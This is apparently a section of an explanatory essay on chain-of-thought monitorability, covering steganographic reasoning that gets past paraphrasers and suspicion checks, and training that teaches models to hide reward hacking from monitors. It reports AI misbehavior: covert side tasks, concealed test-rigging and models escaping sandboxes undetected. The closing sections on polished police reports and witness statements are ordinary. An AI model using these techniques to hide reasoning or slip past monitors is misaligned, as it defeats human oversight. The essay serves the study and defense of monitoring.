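Suppose the paraphraser and the intended reader each spot a hidden 30-bit message half the time. The message gets through only when the paraphraser misses it and the reader spots it, so on average 30 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 7.5 bits, get through. Even if each spots it 90% of the time, 30 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 2.7 bits, get through.

Roger and Greenblatt therefore added a second defense. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to score how suspicious each answer looked, from 0 to 1, and penalized any answer that scored above 0.5. This caught the most blatant methods, including some that carried a lot of information past the paraphraser. The researchers adapted one of these methods so that it escaped the penalty, but the adapted version carried only about 2 bits per answer through the paraphraser. The limit of 3 bits per kilobyte assumes both defenses are in place.

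It is better to check the original answer before paraphrasing it, because the check relies on the kind of surface detail that paraphrasing removes. Paraphrasing first may remove the odd part while leaving some of the message intact, which makes the check less likely to flag the answer. Roger and Greenblatt scored suspicion before and after paraphrasing but didn't compare the two orders as defenses, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

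A developer who checks the reasoning for hidden messages before paraphrasing it can also find out whether the model produces them. If the paraphraser destroys a hidden message before anyone checks, the model's answers may get worse, but nobody will know the message was there.

### Why a paraphrase is no more faithful than the original

Reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. Roger and Greenblatt stress that paraphrasing doesn't make reasoning more faithful. Suppose a model recommends a supplier because it guessed that the user already prefers that one, but gives delivery times as the reason. A paraphrase will give the same reason in different words, since the text contains no encoded message for the paraphraser to remove.

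Paraphrasing also doesn't reliably make the reasoning correct. In one of their examples, a model had to find the probability of drawing a king and then a heart. It gave the chance of drawing a king as 1/52, as if the deck had only one king, then multiplied that by 1/4 and got 1/20. The paraphrase corrected the product to 1/208 without noting the change, but kept the single king. The correct final answer is 1/52. Anyone checking the original would have noticed that 1/20 was wrong, but the arithmetic in the paraphrase works, so a monitor who reads only the paraphrase has less reason to look closely.

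A model can also leave its plans out of its chain of thought, and paraphrasing can't recover them. Anthropic tested this with Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, by telling it to complete a harmful side task alongside a normal one without alerting a monitor. When the model could reason at length, it succeeded in only about 4% to 5% of attempts, but that was more than any earlier Claude model. It did better because it kept the side task out of its written reasoning.

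### Retraining a model on paraphrased reasoning

Paraphrasing can also serve as a test for encoded reasoning. If a model's success depends on information hidden in its wording, a copy that learns from reworded examples should do worse than one that learns from the originals. In 2025, Roger tried this with an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

1. Roger collected 10,000 chains of thought that had led to correct answers to math problems.
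2. An older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrased them.
3. Roger trained one copy of the base model (the model before it had learned to reason at length) on the originals and another copy on the paraphrases.
4. Both copies solved new math problems.

The two copies were almost equally accurate, which suggests little encoded reasoning in this setting. Copies trained to answer without reasoning, or to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering, did poorly, so the content of the reasoning mattered.

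The paraphrases probably didn't break every link between wording and content. Roger estimated that they broke at least a fifth of the links, so encoded reasoning could contribute up to five times the small accuracy gap between the copies. That would be about 7 percentage points, while reasoning as a whole added more than 50.

This test uses paraphrases of finished reasoning, so it doesn't show how well a model performs when a paraphraser repeatedly interrupts its reasoning. Roger also tried that in an exploratory test, and performance fell. But splitting the text into chunks also lowered performance, so the loss of hidden information may not have been the cause.

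Anthropic has since made the test part of its evaluations of new models, including Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Claude Mythos Preview in April. In April, it used 9,000 math transcripts, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the paraphraser, and again found very similar accuracy with the originals and the paraphrases. Because the test was expensive, the company ran it on an earlier version of the model instead of the final one. It argues that this shouldn't matter much, because most of the training was already complete and encoded reasoning would probably emerge gradually. It also warns that a model without encoded reasoning may still fail to write down everything a monitor needs.

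Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, includes a different test, which measures how well the model can control what appears in its chain of thought. The model was among the best Anthropic had tested at this and at completing covert side tasks. Anthropic calls the result "weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor". A model that can control its written reasoning well has less need to hide coded messages in it.

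### How to read the result of the test

In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) argue that either result of the retraining test is ambiguous. If the two copies do equally well, the original reasoning may have contained nothing hidden, the paraphraser may have preserved the hidden information, or the copy trained on the originals may have failed to learn the code from a limited number of examples. If the copy trained on paraphrases does worse, the paraphraser may have removed a hidden message or just damaged the ordinary reasoning.

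To see how often this happens, they trained a model to hide signals in summaries of loan applications. They tried six kinds of signal, each revealing whether the lender would accept the applicant. A mild paraphraser, with instructions adapted from Roger's, left five of the six at least partly readable. A more aggressive one weakened most of them, but it also lost or distorted relevant content in 12% to 24% of the summaries, depending on the signal. In one summary, it changed annual expenses of $18,742 to monthly expenses of the same amount.

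The aggressive paraphraser tended to drop precise figures and bad news, such as high expenses. In a test on 2,000 summaries with no hidden signal, a second model had to predict the lender's decision. Paraphrasing raised its accuracy from 71% to 74% on applications the lender accepted and lowered it from 67% to 59% on those the lender rejected. A loan officer reading the paraphrases would probably approve some applicants who should have been turned down. *Conceptual Steganography* (Zhou and May, 2026) also finds that some hidden content survives paraphrasing, though a paraphraser with information about what to look for can remove much of it.

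These results don't show that Anthropic's models had encoded reasoning that the test missed. Anwar and colleagues planted the signals deliberately, and they acknowledge that signals that emerge on their own might be messier and easier to destroy. A loan summary also gives a writer more freedom than a math solution, so the math results deserve somewhat more trust but may not apply to other kinds of work.

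The choice of paraphraser may also matter. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher. Ordinary GPT-4.1 recovered more of the hidden information than the newer GPT-5 did, perhaps because ordinary GPT-4.1 shares tendencies with the model that wrote the text. Anthropic's tests used one Claude model to paraphrase another, so they would be worth repeating with a paraphraser from a different company.

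Anwar and colleagues propose measuring hidden information by its usefulness instead. They give the same text to the model that wrote it and to a trusted model of similar ability, and compare how much it helps each of them:

gap = (writer's score with the text − writer's score without it) − (trusted model's score with the text − trusted model's score without it)

Suppose both models solve 40% of problems without the text. With it, the writer solves 90% and the trusted model solves 60%. The text raises the writer's score by 50 points and the trusted model's by 20, a gap of 30 points. In the loan experiment, this measure detected all six signals, with gaps of 27 to 52 points.

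A gap can also appear without hidden information, because the writer's style can lower the trusted model's accuracy. For one signal, the trusted model's accuracy rose from 48% to 65% when it first rewrote the summaries in its own style, so style accounted for much of the original gap. The method also requires someone to choose the right task to test, and a model with information about the method could score badly on purpose.

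The same measure can be used to train a better paraphraser. On a simple task about coin flips, Anwar and colleagues rewarded a small model for paraphrases that reduced the gap without changing the writer's answer. The model learned to put the hidden information into a form the trusted model could use, and the gap nearly disappeared. This would help a monitor more than a paraphraser that only scrambles the message, but the experiment covers only this one task.

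### How hard encoded reasoning is to learn

A model that can hide a message can't necessarily hide its reasoning. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) compares three skills: hiding a message supplied by the researchers, reasoning in an obvious code, and working through a calculation inside text that appears to be about something else. Only the last, which the paper calls steganographic reasoning, would let a model think through a plan without raising a monitor's suspicion.

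The researchers trained six models on correct examples of each skill. The calculation was a running count. The table lists how many training steps each model needed to get 95% of the hidden values right.

| Model | Hiding a supplied message | Steganographic reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 500 | 10,200 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1,000 | Not within 10,000 |
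| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | Not within 21,000 |
| Inkling | 1,000 | Not within 2,000 |

All the models learned to reason in an obvious code within 200 steps. Across this task and a harder one, the models that learned steganographic reasoning needed 2.4 to 20 times as much training to learn it as to learn to hide a message.

Training by trial and error, which is closer to how a model might pick up the skill by accident, worked even less well. Qwen3.6-35B learned to hide messages almost perfectly in about 100 steps. But after 760 steps of training in steganographic reasoning, it got only 69% of the values right, compared with 50% for guessing. It got the first value or two right but was close to chance by the third. Schulz and colleagues think the model worked out the early values internally and wrote them down, without using the hidden text to continue the calculation.

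They suspect the task is difficult because the model must read the last hidden value, calculate the next one, hide it and write a sensible sentence about another subject, all at once. If this is right, the capacity Roger and Greenblatt measured overstates the danger of encoded reasoning, because it counts every bit a decoder could recover, whether or not a model could reason with it.

The exception was a task whose answer involved many arbitrary choices, where GPT-5.5 learned steganographic reasoning from instructions and examples alone. It got 92% of the hidden calculations right, compared with 46% when it answered without writing any reasoning. Model size also seemed to matter. When the researchers rewarded only the correct final answer, Qwen3.6-35B stayed at chance, but a model about 11 times as large reached 100% within 30 training steps.

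Schulz and colleagues say nobody has yet observed steganographic reasoning in a production model. But they tested the strongest models only with prompts, so an AI company that trained such a model to hide its reasoning might have more success. They also point out that the work of AI agents involves many arbitrary choices. Much of that work is code, where a weak paraphraser has the most trouble telling which choices it can safely change.

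## What tidier reasoning costs a monitor

So far, hidden codes appear mostly in laboratory experiments, so a monitor usually relies on what a model writes in plain words. In an invented example, a coding agent can't get the last test to pass and writes, "Date test still failing. Could just return the value it expects... not really what they asked for. Fine, do it." A tidier version might read, "The last test expects a specific value, so the function returns that value."

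Both passages describe the same cheat, and a careful monitor could catch it in either. But the second omits the hesitation and the admission that the user wanted something else. Reasoning can lose warning signs like these when another model paraphrases it, when a company shows a summary instead, or when training rewards neat reasoning. Any of these could lower monitorability, which is how well a given monitor can detect misbehavior from the information available to it.

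### Paraphrased reasoning

No study found so far has compared how often monitors catch misbehavior in raw reasoning and in a paraphrase of the same reasoning. The experiment would be fairly simple, because researchers could reword finished transcripts without changing what the model did:

1. Collect transcripts of agents that misbehaved and agents that didn't, using evidence other than the reasoning (such as tests the agent couldn't see) to tell which is which.
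2. Have a weaker model paraphrase each chain of thought, and have another model polish it.
3. Give every version to the same monitor, and adjust its threshold so that each version produces the same share of false alarms.
4. Compare how many of the misbehaving agents the monitor catches.
5. Repeat this with a monitor trained on rewritten reasoning, to see how much of any loss it can recover.

*Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that monitors often flag harmless reasoning. Some of the wording that triggers these false alarms may be noise, and paraphrasing could reduce them by removing it.

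Suppose 20 of 10,000 transcripts contain misbehavior. With the raw reasoning, the monitor flags 16 of the 20 and 5% of the rest, or about 515 transcripts. With paraphrased reasoning, it flags 14 of the 20 and 1% of the rest, or about 114. The monitor misses two more cases with paraphrases, but a reviewer with time to check only 114 transcripts would find 14 cases by checking all those flagged, compared with three or four by checking 114 picked at random from the 515.

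As with hidden messages, a developer can avoid the problem by checking the original first, but outsiders often don't have it.

### Summaries in place of raw reasoning

*Beyond Training* (2026) summarizes how much of a model's reasoning three companies let customers see, according to their documentation in May 2026. OpenAI returned a summary of the reasoning and a count of the hidden tokens. Anthropic let customers choose the full text, a summary or nothing, with nothing as the default for its Fable and Mythos models. Google let customers view the model's thinking in one of its consoles. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, from August, describes Anthropic's service as returning only a short summary, so the full text may not have been available for every model.

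*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) gives two main reasons why companies hold back raw chains of thought. Competitors could use them to train their own models, and they sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. However, developers that took part in a pilot risk assessment by METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shared raw chains of thought under agreed terms. Google DeepMind says it may do the same when a particular safety question calls for it.

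Summaries leave out most of a model's reasoning. On programming-contest problems, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* found that Claude models' hidden reasoning was about five times as long as the summaries. One summary covered only the end of the reasoning, about how to format the answer, and left out all the mathematics. This probably happened because a cheaper, weaker model writes the summaries and doesn't always follow the reasoning.

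In 9 of 18 traces from Claude Opus models, the answer appeared in the hidden reasoning before its derivation. This matters to a monitor because the derivation may be a justification for an answer the model already had. A summary that put the steps into a sensible order would hide this. But the researchers were looking for odd cases, so these examples don't show how often summaries mislead.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that summaries may also drop hedges, backtracking and self-correction, and make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was. They didn't test this, but it is plausible because the clinical summaries described earlier often left out the writer's doubt.

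The closest thing to a test of how summaries affect detection was accidental. In early monitoring experiments, evaluators had GPT-5's raw reasoning but only summaries of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. With access to this material, monitors' detection rate for misbehavior rose by more than 50 percentage points for GPT-5 but by much less for Claude. The summaries could explain the difference, but monitors also caught Claude very often without seeing its reasoning, which left less room for improvement.

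### When training cleans up the text but not the behavior

Training can remove warning signs before the model writes a word. Suppose a coding model earns 1 point whenever its program passes the tests. Honest attempts pass 40% of the time, and rigging the tests works 90% of the time, so the model learns to rig them. The developer notices passages about rigging in the chain of thought and subtracts 1 point for each attempt that contains one. The average rewards are now:

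| What the model does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.4 |
| Rigs the tests and writes about it | 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 |
| Rigs the tests and doesn't write about it | 0.9 |

The penalty makes honest work score higher than open cheating, but cheating that the model doesn't write about scores higher still. If the model can rig the tests without writing out a plan, training will push it to do so, and the developer will see the worrying passages disappear even though the cheating continues. If it can't, the penalty may work as intended.

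*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes an early result that Baker and colleagues reported in 2025. Reading a model's chain of thought helped monitors catch reward hacking, where a model earns its reward in a way the developers didn't intend. But training the model against such a monitor could encourage it to conceal the hacking.

Developers therefore try not to grade the reasoning, though they don't always succeed. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear drop in monitorability, so a little accidental grading may do little harm, but OpenAI couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

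But leaving the reasoning alone isn't always enough. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, rewarded three open-weight models only for their final answers, but the rewards contradicted the instructions. For comparison, they trained a second copy of each model with the correct reward. A monitor then read the instructions and the reasoning and judged whether the model was pursuing the stated task.

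The monitorability score in the table is the share of reasoning from the wrongly rewarded model that the monitor flagged, multiplied by the share of reasoning from the correctly rewarded model that it did not flag. A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that guesses by coin flip scores 0.25.

| Instruction | What the flawed reward favored | How often the models did it | Monitorability score |
|---|---|---|---|
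| Stay within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 100% | 0.30–0.34 |
| Score two equally good answers | Favoring the one from Gemini | 93–100% | 0.01–0.04 |
| Write a program that passes all tests | Passing only some of them | 59–67% | 0.01–0.26 |

On average, the monitor flagged only 18% of the cases in which a model hacked its reward. Some answers were three times the length limit, even though the reasoning was mostly about staying within it. Training had not rewarded these models for sounding obedient. Yan and Hewitt think the models reason about what the prompt asks for, even as training teaches them to do something else.

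The monitor didn't see the answers, though, and could have counted the words if it had. The coding scores also varied a lot between training runs. The result is most worrying for faults that are hard to see in the answer, such as the bias toward Gemini.

To make cheating easier to see, Yan and Hewitt tell the model during training what the reward seems to favor. They showed a language model a range of outputs and their rewards, and had it guess what was being rewarded. Adding the best guess to the prompt raised monitorability by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. One model then wrote, "We need to produce buggy solution". The method doesn't necessarily reduce cheating, because it picks the guess that most helps an untrained model earn the flawed reward.

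### Whether shorter reasoning hides more

Developers also train models to reason more briefly, because longer reasoning costs more money and takes more time. This training could remove the passages a monitor needs. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues tested this on three small open-weight models in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026). They trained the models to be brief in three ways: cutting off any response that exceeded a limit, giving the model a target length, and rewarding answers that were shorter than the model's other attempts at the same problem.

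The monitorability test added something to the prompt that might sway the answer, such as a sign of the user's political views or a claim that most doctors would choose a particular diagnosis. A monitor that saw only the reasoning had to tell when this addition had changed the answer. Monitorability mostly survived, except under very heavy compression. This is probably because one sentence is enough to show that a model is following the user's suggestion, even if the rest of its reasoning is cut by half.

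Monitorability depended on how much shorter the reasoning had become, not on its length. A model that started with very long reasoning could still write more than another model after training and yet be much less monitorable.

This result is more hopeful than Yan and Hewitt's, but it comes from an easier test. Yan and Hewitt point out that when the bad influence is in the prompt, the reasoning often mentions it, and a monitor can succeed just by matching the two. In their own experiment, the influence came from training, so the prompt contained nothing to match.

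Faithfulness held up less well. Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured how much the reasoning helped other models predict the original model's answers to similar questions:

faithfulness = (accuracy with the reasoning − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If the predictors are right 60% of the time without the reasoning and 72% with it, they gain 12 of a possible 40 points, for a score of 30%. The score fell in 11 of 15 combinations of model and training setting. But one method cut Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65% and raised the score from 29.8% to 33.1%, so brevity alone can't explain the drops.

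In most cases where the score fell, it fell mainly because the models had become less consistent. Before training, one model predicted diabetes in every patient with a diabetic glucose level and almost nobody else, and its explanations gave glucose as the deciding factor. After training, its explanations still gave a slightly raised glucose level as the main risk, but it predicted diabetes in only about half of those patients, and in about a quarter of patients with normal glucose. Its faithfulness score on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. A doctor reading one explanation would have no reason to suspect that the model might give the opposite answer on the next try.

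### Training a model to be easier to monitor

If training can make reasoning less informative, it might also be able to make it more so. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded models for reasoning that makes their own output predictable. The model answers the same question several times, and the reward for each attempt is:

reward = (1 / length of output) × log(probability of the output after its own reasoning / average probability of that output after the reasoning from every attempt)

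Suppose the model makes four attempts. It would give the first output with probability 0.8 after the first attempt's reasoning, but with probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 after the reasoning from the other three. The average is 0.25, so the ratio of 0.8 to the average is 3.2 and the reward is positive. If the reasoning were smooth but so bland that it would fit any output, all four probabilities would be the same, say 0.25, so the ratio would be 1 and the reward would be zero.

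The method doesn't use a monitor, so the model doesn't learn what a particular monitor looks for. But a model could also earn this reward by inventing a private code that links its reasoning to its output. The researchers therefore added a penalty for changing which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning.

They tested the method on a small model that earlier training had taught to pass the visible tests and conceal its cheating. A monitor read only the model's reasoning, and hidden tests showed which programs worked.

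| Training | Cheating that the monitor flagged | Other attempts flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| New reward with the penalty | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| New reward without the penalty | 54.5% | 20.1% |

Rewarding only longer reasoning produced chains of thought of about the same length, but the monitor caught just 3.9% of the cheating. The extra information must therefore have come from the content of the reasoning rather than its length. Even with that information, the monitor missed more than 60% of the cheating, so the fix is only partial.

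In another test, the researchers trained gpt-oss-120b to reason more briefly and then applied their method. An AI judge rated the reasoning from 0 to 4 for coverage (whether it included every step needed to reach the answer) and for legibility (whether a person could follow it). The monitorability score was the square root of the product of these two ratings. On hard science questions, brevity training lowered this score from 3.79 to 3.48, and their method recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition math, it recovered only 24% of the loss.

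That score measures how complete and readable a judge finds the reasoning, not whether a monitor catches misbehavior. The loss was also small to begin with. Still, it seems a developer can make reasoning cheaper without losing everything a monitor could use.

### Readable reasoning can help a monitor

Under the same scoring formula, a messy chain of thought doesn't always score better. Reasoning that includes every step (4) but is barely readable (1) scores √(4 × 1), or 2, the same as clear reasoning that skips most of the steps.

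Illegible reasoning is a problem. Davies and Bearman cite research in which leading models departed from standard English and used words in ways that people don't. An OpenAI report on misbehaving agents prints plain-language interpretations beside some of the agents' reasoning, presumably because readers couldn't follow the original. This is probably the best way to use a rewrite, because the reader gets a clear version and can still check the original if something seems off.

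But a clear explanation can also persuade a monitor that a wrong analysis is right. Li, Ma and colleagues had three open-weight models look for security flaws in code, then asked a jury of three OpenAI models to grade the analyses as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and the reference answer. It graded only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. On one open-weight model's analyses, the jury's grades matched the human grades 42% of the time, whereas grading every analysis as correct would have matched them 53% of the time.

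In one case, the model claimed that a stray character in the input would make a program reserve too little memory. The jury unanimously accepted this, even though it could see the reasoning and everything it needed to check it. Two human reviewers rejected the claim because every function involved stops reading at that character. When the researchers made the rules stricter and required quoted evidence from the code, the jury called almost nothing correct.

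In a second experiment, the researchers added hints from supposed authorities to factual questions. A monitor identified which answers had changed, but a simple rule that looked only at the final answer did just as well. The researchers tried seven times to find a compact mechanism inside the model that produced the change and failed each time, so nobody could confirm that the reasoning was faithful.

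They conclude that faithfulness and monitorability need separate evidence. A monitor may fail on faithful reasoning because the subject is too hard for it, or succeed on reasoning that may not be faithful. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* that the reasoning must contain information about the output, and the monitor must be able to extract that information and judge it correctly. Rewriting the reasoning in clearer English might help the monitor extract the information, but only if the model wrote it down.

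### How monitorable the newest models are

Models increasingly don't need to write down their reasoning. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind it, reports that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

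The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Newer models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words.

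AISI also tested a monitor that saw only actions. In the weakest simulated sandbox (a closed environment meant to limit what a model can reach), Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complex actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehavior takes a lot of reasoning or is hard to hide.

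OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) tracks two abilities that should make a model harder to monitor: solving problems without written reasoning, and controlling what the written reasoning contains. The first improves as the base model gets better at predicting text, and with some changes to architecture. The second can increase with reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and with training on text that other models wrote. If this is right, ordinary progress will make models harder to monitor even if nobody rewards tidy reasoning.

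OpenAI calls both measures imperfect. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models and found that the link between a model's ability to control its reasoning and the difficulty of monitoring it depended on the task and the test. A model may also be able to control its reasoning but not do so.

In March 2026, OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. By September, it was reporting that GPT-6 Astra had much more control over its chain of thought than its predecessors and was substantially less monitorable. Google DeepMind, however, found that Gemini 4 Argon had no more control than an earlier Gemini model after it adjusted for reasoning length. It described Argon's reasoning as legible and informative, though harder to monitor than that of past models.

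### What developers could disclose

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called this kind of monitoring promising but fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. Outsiders can't easily tell whether they have. Davies and Bearman propose that developers regularly report on five conditions that monitoring depends on:

| Condition | What the developer would provide |
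|---|---|
| The model needs written reasoning for hard problems | Access to raw reasoning and details of the architecture, for qualified outsiders |
| People can read the reasoning | An average legibility score from 0 to 4 |
| The reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer | Results from several kinds of faithfulness test, before and after the later stages of training |
| The monitor catches harmful behavior | The share of harmful behavior that it misses |
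| The reasoning adds something to watching actions | Detection rates with actions only, reasoning only and both |

They checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. Each of the five items had been reported by at least one company, but no company had reported all five. The companies' tests also differ, which makes the results hard to compare.

In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) asks every leading developer to publish how its models' ability to work without written reasoning changes as the base models improve. Li, Ma and colleagues want researchers to state, with each claim about oversight, which version of the reasoning they examined, so that nobody takes a good result on raw text as evidence about summaries.

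Disclosure may not change much by itself. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra drew heavy criticism, but the company released the model anyway. Tomek Korbak of OpenAI wrote that this kind of monitoring "has no good substitute now", according to the technology site The Stack.

Access to the raw text is the most useful item on the list for judging how tidier reasoning affects monitoring, because outsiders can't reproduce the other scores without it. They could also use it to give a monitor the raw reasoning and the summary from the same run, and count the problems it catches in each.

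## Ways to polish without losing the warning signs

A developer who has a model's raw reasoning can check the summary against it. Most readers of polished work could make a similar check if they also had the rough version, which usually exists. Other remedies limit what the tool changes or rely on evidence outside the text.

### Before the rewrite

The simplest remedy is to ask the model for fewer changes. In Chen and Chen's tests, models asked to fix only grammar removed almost none of the signs of hostility. Asking a model to preserve tone or doubt also helps, but less reliably. Smaller edits leave rougher prose, and a model can still change more than it was asked to, as one did with the student essay on self-driving cars.

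A length check is also easy to run. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* told models to preserve the content of a review and discarded any version more than 1.25 times as long as the original. This limit guards against additions but not deletions, since removing "possible" makes a note only one word shorter.

Another option is to check the raw text before polishing it, as a developer can do with a model's reasoning. This might preserve many of the warning signs, since Chen and Chen's simulated moderator missed nearly all of the most hostile senders only when they polished their messages. A hospital could do something similar by having a program read each doctor's note before the letter-writing tool does. But a journal can't, because authors usually polish a paper before they submit it.

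### Keeping the original and showing the changes

If nobody can check the raw text first, the tool can save it for later. Programmers already review code this way, in pull requests that show the deleted lines beside the new ones. A reviewer who saw the rainfall programmer's deleted question marks would probably ask about the "+ 1".

With prose, a full comparison may be too cluttered to help, because a chatbot can reword every sentence and leave the whole page marked as changed. A list of the hedges it removed would be quicker to read. For the junior doctor's note, the list would have one line, showing that "Possible pneumonia R base??" became "pneumonia".

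A program that makes such a list has to recognize doubt in many forms. The model Du and colleagues tested on this was usually right but far from perfect, so a list from a similar model would probably miss some changes. A reviewer who takes an empty list to mean that nothing was lost could be worse off than one with no list. The list also wouldn't show other losses, such as the jacket that disappeared from the witness's account.

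### California's rule on police reports

SB 524, a 2025 California law, requires police agencies that use AI to write all or part of a report to keep the first draft for as long as they keep the final report. They must also record who used the AI and which camera footage the report came from. California's *Penal Code section 13663* requires agencies to have a policy under which each such report names the AI program, states prominently that AI was used, and carries the signature of an officer who has checked the facts.

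*SB 524* (2025), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, includes an example that shows why the source material matters. A healthcare worker had testified that an AI tool described an HIV-positive patient as an intravenous drug user because the patient had mentioned pine needles in the yard. Nothing in the polished record would look wrong, but anyone who heard the conversation would see the mistake.

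EFF, a digital rights group that supported the bill, says the drafts will let judges and defense lawyers see which parts of a report were written by the officer and which by the computer. The law creates a problem for users of Draft One, the most popular product, which writes reports from body-camera audio, because it was built not to keep a log of who wrote what. Techdirt's *Axon's Draft One Is Designed To Defy Transparency* (2025) describes an EFF investigation that concluded the product seemed deliberately designed to avoid audits. EFF says that to comply with the law, either its maker, Axon, must change the product or officers must save the drafts themselves.

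However, the draft that the law requires agencies to keep won't show the warning signs AI removed, because the law defines the "first draft" as the first text produced solely by AI. Suppose an officer dictates, "He had something in his hand, maybe a phone," and the tool writes, "The suspect was holding an object." The agency has to keep the second sentence, but this section of the code doesn't require it to keep the first. Comparing the saved draft with the final report therefore shows only what the officer changed. A lawyer may still be able to trace the recording through the audit trail.

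The law's definition of AI covers tools that draft reports from camera recordings or enhance an officer's dictated report. The law therefore seems not to apply when an officer types a report and asks a chatbot to polish it, although that is the closest police equivalent to the junior doctor's request.

The printed notice may make readers more careful, as the "Early Draft" label did in Atlassian's experiment, but labels have had mixed results with code reviewers. Comparing drafts takes time that departments may not have. The committee cites a randomized trial in which AI did not measurably change how long officers spent writing reports. Associations of police chiefs and officers opposed the bill.

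### Witness statements in England and Wales

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts in England and Wales, has focused on declarations instead of drafts. Its interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (February 2026), proposed that lawyers who prepare a witness statement for trial declare that they haven't used AI to generate its content, including by "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" the evidence. That would clearly cover the chatbot's rewording of the witness's sentence about the jacket as "Recognition was immediate."

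The interim report also warned that AI-prepared statements could mislead unless someone was required to keep notes or recordings of the witness interview. Its proposed declaration didn't require this, so a judge who doubted a statement might have nothing to compare it with.

The final report followed in October. According to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026), it recommends that witnesses of fact declare that no AI tool has "generated or influenced" the substantive content of their statements. The aim is to keep the evidence in the witness's own words. *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* (Carolino, 2026) explains that the declaration wouldn't ban any particular tool. The committee that writes the court rules would have to adopt these recommendations.

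The new wording may be harder to apply to polishing, because a witness could honestly believe that "Recognition was immediate" has the same substance as the sentence about the jacket. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports that lawyers aren't sure what counts as influence, and that even routine preparation might count. Legal Futures reported that the injury lawyers' group APIL warned during the consultation of side disputes that would add cost and delay.

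A declaration can discourage rewriting or prompt a judge to ask about it, but it can't restore the words that a tool deleted. Declarations may work better for expert witnesses, who can properly use AI if they explain how. The final report recommends that they give enough detail for the other side to test their evidence. The interim report cites a 2025 survey of 525 experts in which 20% had used AI in their work as expert witnesses. Jacqueline So's *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (2026) reports that one judge has already told expert witnesses to be open about using it.

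### Evidence that polish can't supply

A reviewer can also check the work itself. A simple test exposes the mistake in the rainfall function however neat the code looks, and Nguyen and Bagci's program caught most of the wrong numbers in its sample by recalculating them. For the faults these checks cover, reviewers no longer need the warning signs that rewriting removes. But somebody has to supply the data and write good tests, and the checks miss many faults, such as an overstated conclusion drawn from correct numbers.

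Asking the writer can recover more of the doubt that polishing removed. If the consultant asks the junior doctor, "How sure are you about the pneumonia?", the answer will probably include the bad film and the patient's position. This takes a few seconds in a hospital corridor, but much longer in court or when the question is about a scientific paper. It also favors people who speak confidently, and it depends on the writer remembering what they doubted.

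People can rehearse for questions too. Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses' use of AI* describes a rape trial in which the only prosecution witness had a summary of their recollections on their phone, followed by cross-examination-style questions and suggested answers. The judge halted the case as an abuse of process, and the prosecution appealed. The Civil Justice Council's working group has also said courts need to consider whether cross-examination and the other existing checks are enough.

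### Why detecting polish is a weak remedy

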